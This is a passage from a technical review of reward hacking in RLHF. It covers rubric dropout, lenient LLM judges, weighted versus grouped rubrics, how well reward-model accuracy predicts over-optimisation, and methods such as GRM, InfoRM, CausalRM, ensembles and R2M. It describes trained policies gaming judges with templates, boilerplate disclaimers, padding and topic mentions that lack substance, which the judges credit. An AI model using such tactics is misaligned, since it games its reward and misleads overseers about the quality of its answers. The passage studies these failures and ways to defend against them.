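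Criteria can also repeat within a single rubric. One training rubric, about a common elbow injury in small children, has two criteria for the peak age of two to three years and two for the wider age range. If a requirement appears three times and each copy is dropped independently with 50% probability, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. A variant called block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, so the whole requirement is dropped half the time.

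Block dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in all six combinations of subject and policy size. The largest gain used the weaker of the two repeated runs, and averaging both runs of each method cuts it to under 1 point. The consistent direction of the gains gives some support to the idea that duplicated criteria are easier to exploit, but the comparison tested duplicates within a rubric, not criteria shared between prompts.

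### What the breakdown by criterion shows

*Rubric Dropout* also reports how often the gold judge marked different types of criteria as met at step 600. The table gives results for the largest policy.

| Type of criterion | Full rubric | 50% dropped | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical: awareness of context | 31.3% | 44.0% | +12.7 |
| Medical: communication | 35.4% | 35.9% | +0.5 |
| Science: comparisons | 41.9% | 55.9% | +14.0 |
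| Science: limitations | 52.4% | 64.8% | +12.4 |
| Science: impact | 48.9% | 58.0% | +9.1 |
| Science: examples | 59.5% | 63.4% | +3.9 |
| Science: other | 50.9% | 55.5% | +4.6 |

Dropout helped most on criteria that call for substantial content. This is consistent with the ordinary policy satisfying generic criteria with templates and neglecting the rest, but it only suggests that judges over-credit generic criteria more. Showing this would require measuring how often the training judge credited each type of criterion when the gold judge did not, and the researchers report that figure only for all criteria combined. The type labels also come from the test sets and don't record how often similar criteria appeared in training.

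The policy's responses are better evidence for the fixed-target argument. Late in training on full rubrics, they were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science response reached the length limit. A template like this could have satisfied structural criteria on many prompts.

But the test rubrics shared no criteria with the training rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini still over-credited the trained policies on them. In the answers of the largest medical policy trained on full rubrics, 41.5% of all criteria got credit from GPT-4o-mini but not from the gold judge. The policy had apparently learned something that worked on this judge beyond the criteria it had trained on.

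### A lenient judge is a fixed target too

Even when every prompt has its own criteria, the same judge usually marks them all. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested the judge's effect by changing it while keeping the policy, prompts, rubrics and training settings the same. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B.

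A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the judges' decisions. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three models rejected.

| Training judge | Agreement with panel, medical | Agreement with panel, science | New credits rejected, medical | New credits rejected, science |
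|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 76% | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, most of what the medical policy appeared to learn late in training was therefore wrong by the panel's standards. Running out of easy improvements probably doesn't explain the rising share of errors, because that should have affected the runs with the strong judge too. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points with the weak judge in medicine. On HealthBench, the 7-billion-parameter policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 29.3% and then fell to 27.7%, while the one trained with the strong judge reached 31.6%.

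Mahmoud and colleagues call this verifier failure, meaning that the judge misapplies the rubric. They used language models to sort about 53,000 wrongly given credits by cause. In 36% of cases the judge gave credit for meeting only part of a multi-part requirement, in 35% it gave credit for something the response only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of causes was nearly the same.

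None of these faults depends on a criterion appearing more than once. A policy that mentions every relevant topic without giving the required details could earn undeserved credit on thousands of different criteria, because the judge is lenient in the same way on every prompt.

In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested this kind of leniency on 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion during training. When GPT-5.5 deleted everything the criterion required and left only generic statements, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted the generic statements and left the required content, the two judges gave credit 93.1% and 95.0% of the time.

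In one of their examples, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after receiving a stent, and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The policy's response only mentioned that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marked the requirement as met. A specific criterion gives little protection against exploitation if the judge accepts generic text as meeting it.

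Fan and Yoon respond by having the judge give three scores for each criterion: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. With this and other changes, including rubrics that adapt during training, accuracy on a medical question set was 6 to 20 points higher than with an ordinary judge. This gain doesn't show how much the three scores contributed by themselves.

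A panel of leading models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions, sampled responses, and measured how much less probable the same responses were without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write such responses without being given the rubric. Across the four main runs, this measure had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score. With the weak judge, it stopped improving mid-training, close to the panel's peak, while the training reward was still rising.

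### Gaps in the rubric

Even a perfect judge can only apply the criteria it is given. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the untrained model. The panel models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they were given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they were not.

In ratings from 1 to 7 made without the rubric, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Overall quality fell by 1.02, and responses nearly tripled in length.

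The rubrics help explain this, since 90.2% of their weight was for including particular content and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. Listing the facts a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble.

The breakdown by criterion gives mixed support to the fixed-target argument. The last column shows the policy's improvement as a share of the maximum possible improvement. For example, safety disclaimers rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, which is 47% of the distance to 100%.

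| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training | Room used up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% | 47% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% | 36% |
| List of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% | 25% |
| Specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% | 16% |
| Style and clarity | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% | 12% |
| Verified correctness | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% | 5% |
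| Absence of unwanted content | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% | Fell |

Safety disclaimers improved most, as the argument predicts. Advice to see a doctor suits almost any medical prompt, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that a policy can satisfy such criteria with boilerplate and no real reasoning about safety. Style criteria are just as generic, but they improved less than specific statements did. A stock sentence can fully meet a request for a disclaimer, whereas clear writing has to be produced afresh for each prompt. How easily a policy can satisfy a criterion seems to matter at least as much as how often the criterion appears.

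These percentages come from strong judges, so the disclaimers were in the responses. The table shows what training made more common, not what the training judge over-credited. About 70% of the rubrics' weight was on facts, lists and topics chosen for each prompt, but the policy still got worse by the judges' overall ratings, so prompt-specific criteria alone evidently don't prevent reward hacking.

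A developer can look for gaps in a rubric before training. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model-written rubric that checks only whether a response names Paris as the capital of France, so a response that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. In the paper's method, one model writes a response that earns full marks despite a serious defect, a second model confirms the defect, and a third revises the rubric to catch it. The cycle repeats for up to seven rounds.

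They wrote rubrics in this way for 2,000 real chatbot requests and trained three policies on them. Compared with four other ways of generating rubrics, the repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure. In tests on two generating models, the number of criteria per rubric barely changed, so the improvement came from better criteria rather than more of them. All the rubrics were prompt-specific, so this is good evidence that prompt-specific criteria vary a great deal in quality.

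Criteria can still be repaired after training starts. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* describes DR Tulu, a system that adds negative rules whenever it detects a new form of reward hacking. These changes respond to what the policy does, whereas dropout changes the criteria at random.

### Easy criteria that make up for missed ones

A rubric can contain the right criteria and still reward the wrong response because of how it adds up the points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that training on weighted sums made medical answers less appropriate, and attributed this to easy criteria compensating for missed critical ones. Reminding a patient to drink water may earn as many points as recognising an emergency, even though it is much easier.

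The researchers measured the incentive before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording the change in reward on a scale of 0 to 100. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, less than the 1.1-point change from a harmless paraphrase. A policy could therefore increase its reward by mentioning one more medical term, even if it dropped the main advice.

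The same trick did not work on science rubrics, whose criteria require work such as a full derivation. Naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases. This supports using specific criteria, provided they require work a judge can check. But training still lowered the science policy's appropriateness score by 11.2 points on a separate set of general criteria, because the policy added correct but unrequested material.

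The proposed remedy is protocol-level rubrics, in which a model sorts each checklist into two to five groups before training. In medicine, the groups might cover ruling out emergencies, choosing tests and deciding what the patient should do next. A response earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit regardless of what else the response contains.

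Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria, and the policy meets two easy ones 90% of the time and a critical one 20% of the time, independently. Under a weighted sum, raising any of these rates by 10 percentage points adds 3.3% of the group's weight to the expected reward. If the group earns reward only when all three criteria are met, the same improvement adds 1.8% for an easy criterion and 8.1% for the critical one.

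The table shows results for a 4-billion-parameter policy, averaged over three training runs for each reward. Appropriateness is the score on physicians' criteria that the researchers kept out of training, and coverage is the usual HealthBench score.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, extra weight on critical criteria | 25.3 | 32.0 |
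| Weighted sum, shorter length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Original criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One rating for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Protocol-level groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Weighted sum plus one fixed criterion | 34.2 | 33.7 |
| Protocol-level groups plus one fixed criterion | 43.1 | 35.3 |

Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shorter answers and heavier weights on critical criteria recovered almost none. A single rating for the whole checklist did as well as protocol-level groups, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' earlier finding that single ratings beat weighted sums. No version restored appropriateness to the untrained model's level. Points still add up across groups, so a policy can make up for failing one group by satisfying another.

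The last two rows offer the best evidence for repeating a criterion. The researchers added the same item to every checklist, which required the response to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Adding it raised appropriateness by 8.2 points with the weighted sum and 6.3 with protocol-level groups, and coverage also rose slightly. Viswanathan and colleagues had also added one criterion to all their checklists, but did not measure its effect separately.

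Part of the gain follows from the setup, because the fixed criterion covers nearly the same things as the physicians' criteria. The training judge also applied it crudely. It failed 54.0% of the untrained model's answers, and a stronger judge considered about half of a sample of those failures unwarranted. Adding unnecessary rubric terms to the answers raised the failure rate to 81.7%, but deleting the key sentence raised it only to 57.1%. The criterion therefore worked mostly as a penalty on padding. A policy can avoid such a penalty with the same shortcut on every prompt, writing less, and here that shortcut countered the padding that the other criteria encouraged.

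## Does better accuracy on unseen comparisons protect against over-optimisation?

A reward model that ranks unseen responses more accurately is safer to optimise on average, but accuracy predicts safety only loosely. Accuracy measures how many pairs the model ranks wrongly, while the harm from over-optimisation depends on which responses it overrates. Arguments for a general reward model usually cite held-out accuracy and rest on the assumption that better ranking makes a model safer to optimise.

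### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Suppose a prompt has 20 possible responses, all equally likely, with qualities from 1 (worst) to 20 (best). Scorer A ranks them perfectly, except that it puts the worst one at the top. It therefore gets 19 of the 190 possible pairs wrong, for an accuracy of 90%.

Scorer B makes only small mistakes. It correctly sorts the responses, from best to worst, into six groups of three and a final group of two, but it reverses the order within every group. It therefore misorders three pairs in each group of three and one in the group of two. The total is again 19, so its accuracy is also 90%.

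The table shows the average quality of the response that each scorer picks in best-of-n.

| Samples (n) | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 4 | 13.8 | 16.2 |
| 16 | 9.1 | 18.3 |
| 64 | 1.7 | 18.0 |

With four samples, both scorers improve on a random choice. With 64, the samples almost certainly include the worst response, which scorer A picks whenever it appears. A cruder version of scorer B that reversed groups of five would be only 79% accurate, but its picks from 64 samples would still average 16.0 in quality.

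Real reward models make both kinds of mistake. For example, Wang, Du and colleagues optimised policies against two equally accurate proxies, and the resulting policies had quite different faults.

### How well accuracy predicts the trained policy

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how closely a reward model's accuracy correlates with the results of optimising a policy against it. They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. They used each reward model in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies, for a total of 90 pairings. For each pairing, they optimised one policy against the proxy and another against the gold model, then calculated the first policy's gain in gold reward as a share of the second's.

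Accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with this share in best-of-n and 0.64 in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Squaring these figures suggests accuracy accounts for about 57% and 41% of the variation, respectively, so proxies with similar accuracy could still give quite different results. The design also probably makes accuracy look more predictive than it is, because flipping labels at random creates mostly random errors. The team did not deliberately give any of the ten proxies a bias towards length or flattery that the others lacked. Their slides for *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* suggest that, even here, random error may not be the only factor.

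The choice of test pairs also mattered. Accuracy was most informative for best-of-n when the test compared middling responses with poor ones, and for reinforcement learning when it compared the best responses with middling ones. Wen and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning optimises harder and so produces more responses near the top, which makes a reward model's mistakes there matter more.

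A reward model can have good overall accuracy across many tasks and still be weak on one of them. In best-of-n on mathematics prompts, accuracy on mathematics pairs correlated with the results at 0.61, while accuracy on chat, code or safety pairs correlated at only 0.24 to 0.34. A developer using a general reward model for mathematics should therefore test it on mathematics. Even that may not be enough for reinforcement learning, where the correlation between mathematics accuracy and mathematics results was 0.15. Wen and colleagues think that different types of prompt may influence one another during training.

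Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. They trained three small T5 language models to write long answers to factual questions. Separate reward models scored relevance, factuality and completeness, so the study tested broad qualities within one narrow task. The researchers trained these reward models for 2 to 5,730 steps, which gave accuracies of 49% to 69% for relevance, 64% to 77% for factuality and 44% to 70% for completeness. For all three qualities, the best policy came from a reward model in the middle of the range.

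The evidence that high accuracy does harm is weak. The reward models used to evaluate the finished policies had accuracies of 69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%, barely higher than the best of the reward models used for training. Only one reward model can be the most accurate, so even if accuracy made no difference, the best of many runs would usually come from a less accurate one. The researchers also stopped each run when the KL divergence passed a limit, so the results provide little evidence about heavy optimisation.

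Chen and colleagues think the moderately accurate reward models gave more useful feedback. For relevance and completeness, the reward model behind the best policy gave more variable scores than the most accurate one. That fits the proof by Razin and colleagues that a policy learns slowly from nearly equal scores, however well they rank the responses. But for factuality, the reward model behind the best policy gave less variable scores, so variability can't be the whole explanation.

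*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reports a larger test, which used many reward models in full RLHF training to see which measures, including accuracy, best predicted the quality of the resulting language models. The 12 measures come from a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations, which covers 12 domains and combines human preferences with questions that have checkable answers.

### Keeping the language model's features

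Three methods of training reward models have improved both ranking on unfamiliar text and resistance to over-optimisation. One is the Generalizable Reward Model (GRM), which Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) describe in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*.

An ordinary reward model starts as a language model with a new, randomly initialised scoring layer. Training that layer can distort the features the language model had already learned. GRM keeps the original text-producing layer beside the scoring layer and trains both on the same features:

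loss = (1 − α) · preference loss + α · text-generation loss.

The preference loss is the Bradley–Terry loss, and α sets the balance between it and the text-generation loss. In the most reliable version, the text-generation loss falls as the model gives a higher probability to the preferred response, so the features must stay useful for writing as well as scoring.

The table shows the accuracy of reward models with 2 billion parameters. The first test uses pairs from the training collection, while HHH and MT-Bench contain different prompts and responses.

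| Training pairs | Reward model | Same collection | HHH | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Ordinary | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | Three ordinary models combined | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| 40,000 | Ordinary | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | Three ordinary models combined | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

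On both unfamiliar tests, GRM trained on 40,000 comparisons beat the ordinary model trained on 400,000. This makes GRM attractive to developers of task-specific reward models, who may have few comparisons.

To test over-optimisation, the researchers trained proxy reward models on 20,000 pairs labelled by a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In best-of-n with up to 405 samples, the 7-billion-parameter GRM reached a gold reward of about 1.5, compared with 0.5 for the ordinary model. Under PPO, the gold reward for the ordinary proxies started to fall early, while GRM's kept rising along with its proxy reward. GRM also remained robust when the researchers flipped a quarter of the training labels.

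The gold model was trained on the whole collection that supplied the prompts for the proxies and the policies, and both it and the larger proxies started from Mistral 7B. The experiment therefore can't detect a bias in that collection's labels. Gao and colleagues call this gap the main limitation of the gold-model design.

### Limiting what the scorer can use

Another method restricts the information that reaches the scoring layer. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, call their version InfoRM. The network turns each response into a normal distribution, draws a random point from it and scores that point. Training maximises

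log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) − β · KL,

where KL is the divergence of the two responses' distributions from a standard normal distribution, added together. A distribution that is the same for every response would cost nothing but would carry no information. The network therefore gains by keeping a detail only if it improves the predictions enough to pay for itself.

Miao and colleagues trained InfoRM on judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, using four base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On response pairs like those in training, its accuracy was usually within half a point of an ordinary reward model's. It was 1.2 to 3.8 points more accurate than the ordinary model on RewardBench, which has different pairs.

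The differences after PPO were larger. With Llama 2, the policy trained against InfoRM won 58.5% of comparisons on helpfulness prompts and lost 13.9% against the policy trained on an ordinary reward model. GPT-4 judged the comparisons because there was no gold reward. Win rates for the ordinary reward model's policies fell markedly in the later stages of training. Win rates for InfoRM's policies fell on harmlessness prompts but not on helpfulness prompts.

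On those harmlessness prompts, a plain KL penalty sometimes helped more than a more accurate reward model. With Qwen2.5, the InfoRM policy won 29.7% of comparisons against a policy trained with an ordinary reward model and the KL penalty, and lost 37.8%.

InfoRM's internal features offer another kind of protection. Responses that GPT-4 had flagged as reward hacking, because they were overcautious, off target or padded, had features far from those of the starting policy's responses. Miao and colleagues penalised that distance, adjusting for how much the starting policy's responses vary in each direction. With the penalty, the result against the same opponent changed to 33.9% wins and 27.1% losses. The penalty can work even if the reward model ranks the suspect responses incorrectly, as long as it represents them as unusual.

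A bottleneck removes information that doesn't help to predict the labels, but bad reasons for a preference can help to predict them. If labellers consistently choose longer answers, length predicts their choices, so the training objective favours keeping information about length.

### Better ranking and a collapsed policy

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduce CausalRM in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*. It extends InfoRM by splitting a response's features into two parts and using only one to compute the score. A second scorer is trained to predict people's preferences from the other part, while the features are adjusted to make that scorer fail. Another loss requires the two parts together to preserve the original information, so the unscored part can hold details such as length and style without affecting the reward.

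The researchers tested it on mathematics, using the correctness of the final answer in place of a learned gold model. The table gives averages over five benchmarks that differ from the training data. GoalRM is an earlier method that trains a reward model's features to separate preferred from rejected responses.

| Reward model | Accuracy in ranking pairs | Correct answers after PPO |
|---|---|---|
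| None (starting policy) | – | 80.0% |
| Ordinary | 83.0% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 82.2% | 88.5% |
| InfoRM | 82.5% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 85.6% | 89.6% |

CausalRM had the highest ranking accuracy and produced the best policy, and Yang and colleagues attribute the better training to the better ranking. The other models' results don't fit such a simple link. InfoRM ranked pairs almost as well as the ordinary reward model, yet its policy lost 30 points of accuracy while its predicted reward and true accuracy diverged sharply. GoalRM had the lowest ranking accuracy but produced the second-best policy.

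InfoRM's failure appeared in the average of three runs, so it was not one unlucky run. But a competing team ran the test, and Miao and colleagues had developed the method for chat and summaries, so poor settings could explain the collapse. Even if they do, ranking accuracy was a poor safety check, because it gave almost no warning of the collapse.

In open-ended conversation, CausalRM raised ranking accuracy on unfamiliar data from 59.7% to 62.3%. The policy trained with CausalRM beat the one trained with the ordinary reward model in 51.3% of comparisons and lost in 16.1%. The judge, Qwen3-Max, is from the same model family as the Qwen2.5 policies, so some of its preference may reflect a shared style.

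A test with a planted shortcut shows more clearly which errors the method avoids. The researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. In 68% of training pairs, only one response had the phrase, and in 94% of those pairs it was the preferred one. In the test data, the phrase was equally common in preferred and rejected responses. On test pairs otherwise like those in training, the ordinary reward model's accuracy fell by 11.4 points, InfoRM's by 4.0 and CausalRM's by 1.7.

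This result is better than CausalRM's design would suggest. The phrase predicted the labels very well, and nothing in the training data marked it as a bad reason for a preference, so the loss favoured keeping it in the part of the network that feeds the score. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one fixed phrase, and a policy under optimisation can try many others.

GRM, InfoRM and CausalRM all change how the reward model learns, which may improve both ranking accuracy and robustness without one causing the other. Their successes therefore don't show that gaining a few points of accuracy in another way would give the same protection against over-optimisation.

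### Tests that resemble optimisation

Held-out accuracy predicts over-optimisation much better when the test pairs are hard and varied. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared 16 ways of building a test from 500 mathematics problems to find which best predicted the over-optimisation of 14 existing reward models.

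They first measured over-optimisation directly, with best-of-n up to 1,024 samples. They fitted the best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues to get a curve f for the gold reward and a curve g for the proxy, and defined the degree of over-optimisation as

γ = ∫ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫ f(x) dx,

where x is the square root of the KL divergence. A value of 0 means that the curves coincide. γ can be large even if quality never falls, so it measures a poor match between proxy and truth as well as actual decline. Measuring it is expensive, at more than 500,000 responses per reward model, which is why a cheap test that predicts it would be useful.

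The table shows how much of the variation in γ was explained by each of six of the tests. Correct answers were the gold reward, and the policy was a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. "Rewritten" means that GPT-4o turned the human solution into a step-by-step one.

| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | What the reward model must do | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, by a human | One, by an early version of GPT-4 | Rank the pair | 3% |
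| One, rewritten | One, by an early version of GPT-4 | Rank the pair | 18% |
| One, rewritten | One, from a random model | Rank the pair | 82% |
| One, rewritten | Three, from random models | Score the correct one above all three | 92% |
| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | Score every correct one above every incorrect one | 94% |
| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | Rank each of the nine pairs (average) | 89% |

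The first test, which RewardBench uses for mathematics, was almost useless here. Human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the rewritten ones 407, while the early GPT-4 version tended to write long solutions. A reward model could therefore pass by preferring the shorter solution. Most of the improvement came from removing clues like this and drawing the wrong answers from many models.

Requiring the reward model to score the right answer above several wrong ones also makes the test more like best-of-n, where one overrated response is enough to spoil the choice. Average pairwise accuracy can hide such errors. In the RMGAP tests, one reward model ranked about 70% of pairs correctly but picked the best of four responses only 49% of the time. Wen and colleagues found that adding responses to each prompt made accuracy a better predictor.

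The 94% deserves somewhat less weight because the tests and γ used the same 500 problems. The best predictor of γ was also not the best predictor of reinforcement learning results. One test explained close to 90% of the variation in γ but 74% of the variation in PPO results, while another explained over 83% of the variation in PPO results. Kim and colleagues suggest that PPO depends more on a steady training signal than on a strict ranking.

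They also tried the approach on code and safety with nine reward models. It predicted best-of-16 results better than the benchmarks RewardBench and RM-Bench did. In safety, reward models with higher RM-Bench scores tended to give worse results. Nine models are too few to be conclusive, but a developer who relied on RM-Bench to choose a reward model for safety might have picked one of the worst.

### New wording and new subjects

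Two reward models can also learn from the same data and generalise differently. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary, or explicit, reward model with the implicit one that DPO uses. Both started from the same language model and were trained with the same loss on the same pairs. The explicit model computes its score by applying a final layer to its internal features, while the implicit model's score is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability after training to its probability before.

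The researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The explicit models were usually more accurate on responses like those in training and on paraphrased or translated versions of them. The implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were not covered in training.

The explicit score depends on the model's internal features. These tend to be similar for two responses with the same meaning, so raising the score of one usually raises the other's. The implicit score depends on the probabilities of particular words, so training that makes one wording more likely may leave the probability of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it.

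Some researchers had suggested a different explanation, that an implicit reward model has the harder job of learning to write good answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues prove that it doesn't need to learn to write them. The model can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one without raising the total probability of correct answers by more than a factor of e^(δ/β). That factor is about 22,000 when δ is 1 and β is 0.1, so a model that produced a correct answer once in a trillion attempts before training could still need tens of millions of attempts to produce one afterwards.

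An experiment supports this. The models had to recognise routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit model ranked 99.3% of test pairs correctly and the explicit model 98.0%, but the implicit model could not produce a single correct route.

The choice between general and task-specific rewards depends on which of these kinds of generalisation matters more. A single reward model for many tasks needs to cope with new subjects. Resistance to over-optimisation probably depends more on coping with new wording, since a policy can change its phrasing without leaving the task. The comparison covered only ranking, but *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) provides some support from alignment itself. Alignment with reward models made robust to reworded inputs produced outputs that won up to 59% of comparisons against outputs from alignment with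 a standard reward model.

### Several reward models at once

A developer can train several reward models and combine their scores instead of making one model more accurate. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, studied such ensembles with the gold-model design. An ensemble can use the average score, use the lowest score, or mark down responses on which its members disagree. If three members overrate a response and a fourth does not, taking the lowest score removes the error.

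How much averaging helps depends on whether the members make the same mistakes. If each of k reward models has errors with variance σ², and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ, the average has an error variance of

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

If quality and error each have a variance of 1, half of an unusually high score from one reward model reflects quality. Averaging four models with independent errors raises that share to 80%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the share reaches only 62%, and adding more models cannot raise it above 67%. If every model overrates long answers equally, using the average or the lowest score does not remove the bias.

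Ensemble members often start from the same language model and learn from the same labels, so they are likely to share errors. *Helping or Herding?*, a 2023 paper by Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, states that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". In the GRM experiments by Yang and colleagues, ensembles made the gold reward more robust, especially when they used their members' lowest score, but GRM did better with a single reward model. Miao and colleagues found that policies trained with InfoRM also beat those trained with ensembles, though usually by smaller margins than they beat policies trained with the ordinary reward model.

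Ensembles should help most with a task-specific reward model trained on a small set of comparisons, provided each member learns from a different sample. Much of the error in such a model comes from chance patterns that vary between samples. Ensembles help much less with a reward based on broad qualities. Copies of a word counter give identical scores, and the compositional scorers that Go and colleagues fitted to separate data already agreed closely. To make an ensemble of compositional scorers useful, a developer would have to vary the language model that rates the qualities, since its misjudgements are the larger risk.

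Several judges grading with a prompt-specific rubric can catch undeserved credit, as the three-model panel in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues did, but they can't supply a criterion that the rubric lacks.

### Updating the reward model as the policy changes

Pausing to collect fresh human comparisons and retrain the reward model is slow and expensive. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper method, R2M, which updates part of the reward model after every policy update.

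R2M lets the reward model read the policy's internal activity, which the researchers had found to be more alike for responses with the same preference label. After each step, it retrains the scoring layer and the component that reads this activity, leaving the rest of the reward model frozen. The training pairs need no new labels because, for each prompt, the response the reward model scores highest counts as preferred and the one it scores lowest as rejected. An extra loss widens the gaps between scores.

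With Llama 3 8B and the reinforcement learning algorithm RLOO, R2M raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 28.4% to 34.5%, and responses became slightly shorter. On Reddit summaries, with a smaller model, the win rate rose from 75.3% to 81.6%. The reward model's held-out accuracy also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6% in the Llama experiment.

Updating the reward model was not enough by itself. When the researchers retrained only the scoring layer, without the policy's activity, the AlpacaEval win rate still improved to 31.0%, but the win rate on summaries dropped to 66.9%, well below the result with a fixed reward model.

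The weak point is that the reward model learns from its own rankings, which give it no direct evidence that the response it ranks highest is bad. Scorer A in the earlier example would mark the worst response as preferred every time it appeared, and training would make it more confident. Huang and colleagues report that R2M led to higher rewards and larger KL divergence, and they interpret this as effective training. Over-optimisation produces the same pattern, so telling the two apart requires checking the quality of the responses. The benchmark results suggest that quality did improve, but the researchers didn't track a gold reward to see whether it would later fall.

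Information from outside the reward model deals with this problem more directly. When Wang, Du and colleagues used the gold reward for a fifth of training responses and penalised ones that were badly overrated, their policy's win rate rose by nearly five points.

Such corrections would help a broad-quality reward whose weights have gone out of date. For example, a positive weight on length becomes outdated once answers are long enough. The corrections cannot add a quality that is missing from the reward's list of qualities. A rubric is easier to extend, because a developer who spots a new trick can write a criterion against it, as in DR Tulu. Fresh labels help a learned reward model most when it covers a single task, because a general one needs them from every task on which the policy has changed.
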